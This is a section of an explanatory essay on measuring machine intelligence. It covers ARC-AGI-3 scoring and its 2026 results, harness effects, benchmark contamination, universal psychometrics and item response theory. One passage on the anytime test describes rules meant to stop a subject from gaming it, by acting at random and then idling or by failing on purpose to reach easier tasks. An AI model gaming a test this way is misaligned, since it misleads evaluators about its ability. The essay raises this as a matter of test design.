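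Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level at the first attempt. ARC Prize (2026) announced at the launch that humans score 100%. This means only that some people could finish each game, not that a typical person could. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The selection also favours people, because the designers sent back any game that too few people could finish and had no matching rule for games that were hard for machines.

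### Scoring a level by its actions

For each level that a system completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by how many actions they took, and uses the middle one. People who failed the level don't affect the baseline.

If the human baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 25, h / a is 0.8 and the level score is 0.64, or 64%. If the system takes 40 actions instead, it scores 25%. Official runs stop a system once it has used five times the human number of actions, here 100, so it scores at least 4% on a level it completes and nothing on one it doesn't complete.

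Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, up to 5/15, so a score of 64% on the third level adds 12.8 points to the game score. A further cap limits the game score to the total weight of the completed levels, so a system that finishes only the first three of the five levels can score at most 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

The foundation's report gives the highest possible level score as 115%, but its formula squares the capped ratio, which gives about 132%. This discrepancy has little effect because no game score can exceed 100%. Because of the cap, a system that needs half as many actions as the baseline gets the same score as one that needs a tenth as many. The test can therefore show that a system has reached human efficiency, but not how far it has exceeded it.

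### Scores from 2020 to December 2026

The first public competition on ARC-AGI-1, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of operations that its developers had written by hand, and for three years most successful entries worked in a similar way. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's competition. The winning team scored 53.5% using test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters using the task's examples before answering. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored above 75%, according to The Decoder.

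ARC-AGI-2 was much harder at first. A team from the chipmaker NVIDIA won the 2025 competition with a score of 24%, at a cost ARC Prize put at $0.20 per task. The team trained a fairly small language model, with four billion parameters, on artificially generated puzzles and combined this with test-time training.

Frontier models' first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were near zero. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games in March 2026. If each game had six levels, a system would get about the same score by matching human efficiency on the first level of six of the 55 games and failing everything else. The previous summer, a much simpler program had scored 12.58% on three hidden games in a preview competition. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture and explored those.

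The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. The Decoder reported that in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2%.

Results from September onward depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, stores and carries from step to step during a test. Under the foundation's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. A provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in a run that cost $26,098, and 99.9% with the adapter, in a run that cost $18,817.

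In another run with the adapter, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people, even on games they could solve.

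The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize, on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same figure. The team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but the grand prize for that test remains unclaimed. Competition systems must run offline on limited hardware, and the winners publish their code.

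Commercial models do not face those limits. Their main scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 were as follows, with the December figures from Faisal:

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
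| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### Is pretraining a prior or experience?

A commercial model has learned from an enormous amount of text, and often from practice problems, before it plays its first game. This training counts as priors if we treat the finished model as the intelligent system, and as experience if we treat the training procedure as the system.

The choice of starting point can change the result a lot. Suppose the solution to a game is 100 bits long, and the model has 70 of them from pretraining and gets the other 30 by playing. If we start from the finished model, priors are 0.7 and experience is 0.3. The developer-aware difficulty can't be much above 0.3, because only 30 bits are left to find. The ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is therefore at most about 0.3. If we start from an untrained network with no relevant priors, experience is 1.0. The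 difficulty then depends on how much of the solution is already in the simplest program that fits the training data. If that program contains almost none of it, the ratio could be close to 1.

ARC-AGI-3 treats pretraining as a prior but leaves it out of the score. Its formula counts only actions within the game, and the designers rely on novel games built on core knowledge to keep other priors from helping. The foundation compares a commercial model to a person who walks into its testing centre with no preparation for these games. Human test scores aren't adjusted for what people learned growing up either, so the comparison is sensible, but only if the model's developers haven't, in effect, prepared it for the test.

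There is evidence that some models had already seen the grid puzzles. The foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think each grid as an array of numbers, without naming the test or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. The foundation concluded that the model's training data must have included a good deal of ARC material, intentionally or not.

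Developers can prepare a model for the hidden tasks without seeing them. They can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, few hidden tasks will be very different from something the model has practised. In Chollet's terms, the score stays high while the generalization difficulty falls. The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, which is why it made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 so different from the public ones. That makes practice on the public games less useful, but a company could still train a model on thousands of invented games, and the foundation can't inspect the company's training data.

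The preparation behind competition systems is at least public. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on the one for ARC-AGI-3. It uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful scripts. Frieder trained no parameters on the test games, so the agent learns during a game only through the model's context and these files. But the system was built for these two tests, and one of the submissions chosen for each used a model further trained with reinforcement learning. The scores therefore partly measure the designer's skill, which Chollet wanted to exclude.

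### Models that start from nothing

Some researchers avoid the question about pretraining by not pretraining their models. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It learned only from the puzzles, about a thousand in all, including the worked examples in the evaluation tasks but not the answers to their test questions. It solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

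Others have found a similar pattern. According to ARC Prize, the Tiny Recursive Model, with about seven million parameters, scored around 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which has no pretraining, scored between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on the set of tasks, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a more recent model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

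If pretraining counts against a system, these models may be more efficient learners than commercial models that score twice as high. This is uncertain because nobody knows how much relevant information a large model's training text contains. The small models also have some priors. Vakde's network, for example, has a built-in way of representing positions on a grid, which helps with grid puzzles. The small models can only solve grid puzzles, so they would score poorly across a wide range of human tasks.

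Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. Its priors are explicit because people wrote them into the program. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per task, thousands of times less than the 2025 winner cost. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with that winner and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so the two systems must have been solving partly different tasks.

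### Actions, dollars or information

Whether machines now learn as efficiently as people depends on how we measure efficiency. GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions as the human baseline, but it cost much more. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they finished it, so the machine cost about 19 times as much as a tester who finished a game.

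Even the dollar comparison depends on which costs it includes. The fee pays mostly for people's time. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a human brain through a game would cost about 0.067 cents, and by that count the machine is about half a million times more expensive. But a commercial price covers hardware, staff and profit as well as electricity, so this comparison isn't like for like either. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to learning. If OpenAI halved its prices, Astra would look twice as efficient by this measure, although it would learn exactly as before. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* nonetheless plots cost against score and calls their relation a key measure of efficiency. The plot is useful to anyone deciding which model to buy, but dollar cost is a poor substitute for measuring a system's priors and experience.

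Actions are closer to what Chollet means by experience, since every action lets the player observe something. But an action count combines the actions used to learn a game with those used to play it. Suppose someone who already knows a level needs 40 actions, a typical newcomer needs 50, and a machine needs 45. The machine used five extra actions to find out how the level works and the newcomer used ten, so the machine explored half as much. The official ratio is only 50/45, or about 1.1, because both used most of their actions to carry out the solution. The foundation estimates the smallest number of actions needed for each game but doesn't subtract it when calculating the score.

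Equal numbers of actions also don't give equal amounts of information. One move may settle which of two rules is right, while a move that carries out a familiar plan may reveal nothing. Chollet's formula would count only the information relevant to the solution, which nobody has measured for ARC-AGI-3. Astra's result therefore shows that a machine can master these games with less interaction than most people need, provided that its pretraining isn't counted and its computation between moves isn't limited.

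### Why the harness changes the score

The low scores of early 2026 seemed odd given what the same models could do elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about whether every network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. In July, OpenAI examined the model's games to find out why it did so badly at puzzles that many people find easy.

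It found two causes in the official harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model also lost the record of its earlier moves. In OpenAI's own products, models keep their reasoning and summarise conversations that become too long.

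With those two settings turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize later found the same kind of gap itself. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter.

Astra's scores at other settings show the same pattern. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. With the standard harness, it scored 17.5% at the low setting but 35.2% with reasoning turned off. The score may be higher with reasoning off because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its replies, which the standard harness keeps.

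In its technical report, the ARC Prize Foundation had argued for another explanation of why models do well at some hard problems and badly at simple games, which is that reasoning models succeed only where they already have plenty of knowledge and a computer can check their answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions, and an unfamiliar game with no stated goal meets neither. The July experiment doesn't refute this, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below 100% even with the new settings. Astra's near-perfect score is harder to reconcile with it, because unless Astra's training included many similar games, it learned to play in a domain it knew little about.

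The foundation defends its standard harness by arguing that a truly general system should be able to decide for itself which notes to keep, and that all models should be compared under the same conditions. But the harness discards private reasoning, which puts models trained to rely on that reasoning at a greater disadvantage. The adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next without writing them down.

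Other harnesses supply more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program, test it against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games to 95.35% without changing its parameters. The model evidently had most of the abilities it needed, but the harness's designers specified how to investigate a game, so they deserve part of the credit.

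High scores on the public games are also weak evidence of how a system will do on new ones. The foundation has released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying the moves of human players. It also tested a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed using three of those games. On a variant of one game outside those three, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. A strategy that works on one game may not help on another, and only hidden games can show how often it will work on new ones.

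### What a single game leaves out

Chollet's formalism separates training from evaluation, but ARC-AGI-3 scores a system while it is still learning. The test ends when the game ends. Later levels require the system to remember what it learned in earlier ones, but usually only for minutes.

The work on Continual-ARC points out that one episode doesn't show whether a system retains a skill. Two systems might finish a game in the same number of actions, but a week later one can play it again without hesitation while the other has to rediscover all the rules. ARC-AGI-3 would give them equal scores, though most people would say that only the first had acquired a skill. A commercial model with fixed parameters resembles the second system, unless its harness saves notes from one game to the next.

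The games are also closed worlds with fixed rules, no randomness, and a definite end to each level, so a player can eventually work out everything that matters. ARC Prize mentioned these limits when it published Astra's results, and said it did not regard the model as artificial general intelligence. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that, according to Faisal, require new ideas instead of known ones. ARC Prize is also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, the ability that the growth premise is about.

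## Can one test measure any cognitive system?

The ARC tests take people as their standard, whereas universal psychometrics is an attempt to measure cognitive abilities without favouring any kind of subject. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda (2014), in *Universal psychometrics*, call its range of subjects the machine kingdom, which covers every system that interacts with its surroundings, including people, other animals, computer programs, hybrids such as a person with a smartphone, and collectives such as a swarm. Hernández-Orallo (2017) later wrote a book on the field, *The Measure of All Minds*.

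### Why IQ tests do not transfer to machines

IQ tests work well for people, and in 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to try them on machines. He had in mind IBM's Watson, a program that had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a much simpler program had done well on IQ tests in 2003. It was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, with about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It recognised a few common types of question, such as "3, 6, 12, 24, ?", and did no better than random guessing on the rest, but it still scored above the human average of 100 on some tests.

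IQ tests work for people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who completes number series well is usually good at many other things, so a narrow test can stand in for a broad one. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that this may not hold outside human populations. A programmer can write a program that completes number series but has none of the abilities that accompany that skill in people. Testers could choose only questions that current programs fail, but they would have to replace the questions whenever programs improved, as website owners already do with the distorted letters meant to keep bots out. Such questions can distinguish people from the programs of a particular year without measuring intelligence.

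An IQ score also gives a person's position within a population, but machines have no natural population. Anyone could lower the average machine's score by writing a thousand bad programs. Testers usually measure a question's difficulty by counting how many people fail it, and this method has the same problem. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that a programmer could build machines that fail the easy questions and pass the hard ones.

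### Tasks, abilities and difficulty

Universal psychometrics starts with tasks instead of populations. A task is an interactive system that shows the subject something, receives an action and returns a reward. In one example, a white ball and a black ball lie in two of three cells, and the subject presses one of three buttons. The button for the white ball's cell earns +1, the one for the black ball's cell earns −1, and the third earns nothing. The same description fits a robot rewarded with points and a chimpanzee rewarded with bananas.

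An ability is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the average performance of a system π on a set of tasks M as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ_μ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where R(π, μ) is its result on task μ, E is the expected value, and p(μ) is the weight of the task. Suppose a robot gets through 90% of small mazes and 30% of large ones. Its maze-solving ability is 60% if the two kinds have equal weight, and 45% if large mazes have three times the weight of small ones. As with Chollet's scope, someone has to choose the tasks and the weights.

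The difficulty of a task can come from the task itself. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, bases it on the complexity of an acceptable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that does well enough. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) expresses difficulty as the number of computational steps in a Levin search, a method that tries out all possible programs side by side. Each extra bit of length halves the share of time that a program receives. A program of L bits that needs t steps therefore succeeds after about 2^L × t steps in total. Taking the logarithm gives

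difficulty = the lowest value of L + log₂ t among acceptable policies

Suppose a policy must earn at least 0.9 points per round to be acceptable, and two policies do. One is 10 bits long and needs 16 steps, which gives 10 + log₂ 16 = 14. The other is 7 bits long but needs 1,024 steps, which gives 7 + log₂ 1,024 = 17. The difficulty of the task is 14, because the search finds the longer but faster policy first, after about 16,000 steps. If 0.5 points were enough, a crude policy of 5 bits and 4 steps might be acceptable. The difficulty would then fall to 7, and the search would take about 128 steps.

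Measuring difficulty in Levin's sense can give very different results from counting failures. Most people fail to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, although a short, fast program can do it. Nearly everyone can read distorted letters, but programmers struggled for years to write software that could. Levin's measure also stays the same when the sample of subjects changes, and a tester can calculate it, at least approximately, before anyone takes the test.

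The formula measures the policy rather than the task's description, and the difference matters. The rules of Go are short, but good play is hard. Another game might show a thousand random pictures and reward the player for always pressing the left button. Its description is long because it includes all the pictures, but the policy is only a few bits long.

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* acknowledges that its definition of difficulty considers only the best policy. A task with a thousand equally good solutions can therefore have the same difficulty as a task with one, though a learner that tries things at random would solve the first much sooner. Gurevich's objection to Chollet's formula applies here too, since program lengths depend on the programming language. Finally, the definition gives the difficulty for a searcher with no prior knowledge, which may differ greatly from the difficulty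 for a person or a trained model. Someone who can already count, for example, needs to learn only a little more to solve a counting task.

### The C-test

The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998, was an early attempt to base a test on such calculations. Its questions look like those in IQ tests. The series "a, d, g, j" continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12. It interleaves one series that goes back a letter at a time with another that goes forward two, so the next letter is g.

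The designers generated series by computer and calculated the complexity of each, again as program length plus the logarithm of running time. They kept a series only if its simplest explanation covered every letter and had no rival of similar complexity, so that one answer was clearly best. They then chose questions with complexities from 7 to 14, because lower ones looked trivial to them and higher ones were very hard.

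People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on IQ tests. This was encouraging, because the designers had calculated the difficulty of every question without using any data about people. But the 2003 program scored slightly better than people on the C-test, and solved some of the high-complexity questions. A specialised program could do well without any broader ability because all the questions were of one kind, not because the difficulty calculations were wrong.

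*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, uses similar ideas to propose a "human-agnostic" test for current AI models. The test is based on compression and prediction, and its problems increase in complexity. The history of the C-test is a reason for caution about what high scores on such problems would show.

### The anytime test

One way to broaden the C-test is to replace letter series with interactive environments, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn that measure into a test that people could run. The measure can't be computed, and they found other problems with it. About 95% of the weight falls on roughly 16 very simple environments, and in many environments the subject's actions don't affect its reward.

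They therefore admit only environments that are reward-sensitive and balanced. In a reward-sensitive environment, at any point, the subject can still affect its total reward within a limited number of actions. In a balanced environment, rewards lie between −1 and +1, and a subject that acts at random has an expected total of zero. The complexity of an environment is the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time, so a longer wait for a response makes an environment count as more complex.

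The test then works as follows:

1. The complexity level starts at 1 and the time slot at one microsecond.
2. The algorithm picks an environment that the subject has not yet met, with a complexity at or just below the current level. If none is left, the level rises by 1.
3. The subject acts until the slot ends, and the algorithm records its average reward, R.
4. The level is multiplied by 1 + R/2. From level 8, a reward of 0.5 leads to level 10, and a reward of −0.5 leads to level 6.
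5. The time slot grows by half, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

The test is called an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any time. The score is the average reward over all the environments so far, and it becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

Two rules discourage cheating. The first reduces the number of actions that count when a subject waits, because it could otherwise act at random until it happened to be ahead and then do nothing. If it takes ten actions in the first half of a time slot and then stops, only the first five count. The second lowers the difficulty level only in proportion to negative rewards, so a subject that fails on purpose to get back to easy environments lowers its score.

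Time slots start so short because the tester may not know how fast the subject is. The slots exceed one second after 35 rounds, which together take only about three seconds. But the score still depends heavily on speed. In 20 minutes the algorithm runs 49 environments. A person who needs four seconds for each action can act in only the last 11 and scores zero in the others. If the person averages 0.5 in those 11, the final score is about 0.11. A program a thousand times faster can act in 28 environments, and if it also averages 0.5 in those, it scores about 0.29.

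Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intend speed to affect the score, though it matters less as the test gets longer. They also describe a version that limits the number of actions instead of the time. A subject that does badly on the timed version but well on the other is slow but able.

The scoring could also give similar averages to able and less able subjects who reach very different levels. The complexity level rises when a subject does well and falls when it does badly, so if the level settles, the subject's gains and losses there must roughly cancel. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect the level to keep rising for any intelligent subject, because complex environments contain many simple patterns that the subject can exploit, but they leave open whether this holds for their measure of complexity.

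### People against a simple program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) used a simplified version of the test to compare 20 people with Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard method by which a program estimates the value of each action in each situation and updates its estimates as it receives rewards. The people were doctoral students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

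Each person faced seven environments with three to nine cells. Two other agents, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in fixed repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards behind it and Evil left negative ones. The subject moved between the cells too, and had to work out which agent was which and where the rewards would be. The smallest environment allowed 20 steps and the largest 80, for a total of 350 steps across all seven. Q-learning received the same environments in the form of data. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull for Evil would have given them a hint.

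Q-learning's average reward was 0.259, compared with 0.237 for people, on a scale where acting at random should average zero. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506), but with only 20 people, this doesn't show that the two were equal. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09, which rules out the large human advantage one would expect from a test of intelligence.

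The experiment also tested whether complexity predicts difficulty. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated each environment's complexity by compressing the patterns that Good and Evil followed. Rewards fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. Complexity accounted for about 7% of the variation in people's rewards and 20% in Q-learning's, possibly because people brought prior knowledge to the task while Q-learning started afresh in each environment.

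Some features of the experiment favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and chosen one that suited environments of this kind. The test was not adaptive, so it could not move people on to harder environments, and Good and Evil never reacted to what the subject did. But because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, they also concluded that the test was not general enough. They thought that choosing environments at random with a preference for short programs produces mostly simple patterns and hardly any rich interaction, and that a better selection would include more environments in which subjects build on earlier knowledge or deal with other agents. They ended by proposing "universal psychometrics" as the name for a new discipline.

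Their conclusion is reasonable, but they reached it by comparing the test's ranking with one they already trusted. Everyone agrees that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, so the test must have missed something. The mathematical definition was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary, but they needed one to show that the test was inadequate. If a machine's intelligence were in dispute, there would be no trusted ranking to check the test against.

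### Interface, speed and reward

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, argued that the 2011 test may well have been universal, since people and a program could both take it, but that it did not measure intelligence properly. In their account, a universal test must give every subject exactly the same task through an interface that suits that subject. An interface is fair if it neither adds information about the task nor hides any. Many interfaces could meet this condition, and the choice among them can affect how well a subject does. The 2011 environments could appear as a string of characters or as coloured squares, and people would do much better with the squares, though both contain the same information.

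Any fixed pace for a test will also be too fast or too slow for some subjects, whatever their abilities. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, can remember where the numerals 1 to 9 were on a screen after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, which is too short for most people. Plants, which some researchers credit with a form of cognition, react far more slowly than animals.

The subject must also want the rewards. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest giving an ape two pieces of fruit for a high reward, one for a middling reward and none for a low one. An ape that is no longer hungry may stop trying, and its score will then fall even though its ability has not. A tester who doesn't know what the subject wants has to find out before the test can begin.

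Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's solution is to define a subject's score as the highest it would get under any combination of pace and presentation:

U(π, M) = max_θ Υ(π, M, θ)

Here M is the set of tasks, θ is a combination of pace and presentation, and Υ is the subject's score under that combination, given unlimited time. This matches common practice with people who have disabilities. A patient who can move only their eyelids may seem unconscious until someone notices they can spell words by blinking. Nobody would then treat the earlier failures as evidence of low intelligence.

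The same reasoning applies to the harness in ARC-AGI-3. By this definition, the higher score that GPT-5.6 Sol got with OpenAI's settings is the better estimate, because those settings gave the model no information about the games. It is less clear how to treat a harness that includes instructions for investigating a game, since these add a method but no facts about the particular game.

A tester can't try every combination, and so can't be sure that the best one found is the best possible. The measured score is usually an underestimate. A long search can also cause an overestimate, because the subject may learn from the attempts and become more able. Testers can avoid this problem with programs they can reset, but not with people or animals.

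For these reasons, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo think a test that could measure any natural or artificial subject in a reasonable amount of time is only a theoretical idea. They think universal tests are feasible in restricted settings, such as a virtual world where testers already know how the subjects communicate and what they want. They do not propose to replace IQ tests for people, because a tester who knows what kind of subject is taking the test should use that knowledge. A universal test is for subjects the tester knows nothing about.

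## How does item response theory separate ability from difficulty?

A percentage score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the ability of whoever answers them. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a medical AI system that scores 20% on one set of medical questions and 99% on another, and ask which result to trust. Neither figure shows how much medicine the system knows unless we also know how hard the questions were. Likewise, if system A gets 80% on an easy test and system B gets 60% on a hard one, the percentages don't show which is more able.

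Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the probability of success on a test item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and international school surveys such as PISA use it. IRT estimates difficulty from test-takers' results, whereas universal psychometrics can calculate it from the task itself, for example as the effort of searching for a solution.

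### The three formulas

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest model in 1960. It has one number for the taker, ability (θ), and one for the item, difficulty (b):

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The two-parameter model adds discrimination (a), which determines how steeply the chance rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

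The three-parameter model also allows for guessing. A taker with no relevant ability still succeeds with probability c, which should be about 0.25 on a question with four options:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a system of ability 1, the formulas give these chances of success:

| Discrimination and guessing | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, c = 0 | 73% | 27% |
| a = 2, c = 0 | 88% | 12% |
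| a = 1, c = 0.25 | 80% | 45% |

If every item on the easy test has a difficulty of −1, every item on the hard test has a difficulty of 1, and Rasch's model holds, then A's ability is about 0.4 and B's is about 1.4. On a test with items of difficulty 0, A would score 60% and B 80%, so B is more able despite its lower score on the original test.

These models assume that a single ability accounts for the results. They also assume local independence, which means that once we know a system's ability, knowing whether it got one item right doesn't help us predict whether it will get another right. Five questions about the same passage may violate this, because a system that misreads the passage may get all five wrong.

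### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Usually nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so both must be estimated from a table with a row for each system, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 for each success or failure. *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, 2016) describes a method devised by the statistician Allan Birnbaum. It starts with rough abilities, such as the number of right answers, and finds the item parameters that make the observed results most probable. It then holds those parameters fixed, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative that treats abilities as random draws from a population and estimates the item parameters first by averaging over that population.

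Two systems with the same percentage score can have different ability estimates. In a small example, three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and discriminations of 1, 1 and 2. System X gets the first two right and system Y gets the last two right, so both score 67%. In the two-parameter model, the most probable ability is 0.52 for X and 1.31 for Y. Y's estimate is higher because its right answers include the item with the highest discrimination, not because that item is the hardest. If all three items had a discrimination of 1, both estimates would be 0.80.

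A system that gets everything right has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more probable. A statistician can get a finite estimate by assuming a distribution of abilities in advance, but it then depends heavily on that assumption. A perfect score therefore gives little idea of how able the system is.

An item gives the most information about a system when its difficulty is close to the system's ability. With a discrimination of 1, an item that matches the system's ability gives about five and a half times as much statistical information as one that is three units too easy. Adaptive tests therefore choose each new item to match the latest ability estimate. This can save a lot of money, since Zhuang and colleagues put the cost of running one language model through the HELM benchmark at $10,000 or more.

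Researchers can also put results from different tests on one scale if the tests share some items, called anchors. If the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.5 in one Rasch analysis and −0.2 in another, adding 0.7 to every ability and difficulty in the second analysis makes the two comparable.

### Negative discrimination

If an item has negative discrimination, weaker systems are more likely than stronger ones to answer it correctly. This often means the answer key is wrong. Zhuang and colleagues give an example from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The item with the most negative discrimination asked why demand for rentals had decreased, but the recorded answer was that demand for better housing had increased.

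In their 2016 experiments, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tested the idea on 128 classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. They deliberately mislabelled 10% of the 200 points in one dataset, and exactly those points had negative discrimination. Strong classifiers tended to put these points in their true categories, which didn't match the false labels and were therefore scored as wrong.

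The experiments also included an imaginary classifier that always gave the recorded label. It scored 100%, but many ordinary classifiers received higher ability estimates because it agreed with wrong labels that strong classifiers disagreed with. When the researchers removed the items with negative discrimination, this classifier had the highest ability estimate.

Removing such items is common, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that some may be unusual cases with correct labels. In heart disease data, for example, many were patients who resembled those in the other category. This matters for a machine that surpasses the rest of the population, because if all the other strong systems get an item wrong, the machine may receive a lower ability estimate for getting it right.

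The guessing parameter was also hard to interpret. With three categories, a random guess is right about a third of the time, but the estimates for four example items ranged from almost 0 to 0.71. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that the parameter had only given the curves extra freedom to fit the data. They developed the approach in *Item response theory in AI* (2019), where they acknowledge that the results depend on the population of classifiers. *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity* later applied it to 509 datasets, treating each dataset as an item.

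### From one ability to a profile

A single θ cannot describe systems that are good at different things. Multidimensional IRT gives each system several abilities, and each item a separate discrimination for each ability. With two abilities, the formula is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂)))

where a higher d makes the item easier. The result for each system is an ability profile instead of a single score.

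Let θ₁ be verbal ability and θ₂ spatial ability. X has the profile (2, 0) and Y has (0, 2). On a purely verbal item with d = 0 and a₁ = 1, X succeeds 88% of the time and Y 50%. On the corresponding spatial item the figures are reversed. On an item with a discrimination of 0.5 for each ability, both succeed 73% of the time.

In this formula, enough verbal ability can make up for having no spatial ability. That is unrealistic for a task that requires both, such as following written directions through a maze. Chen and colleagues also describe models in which a test taker needs every relevant skill to answer correctly, allowing for lucky guesses and careless slips.

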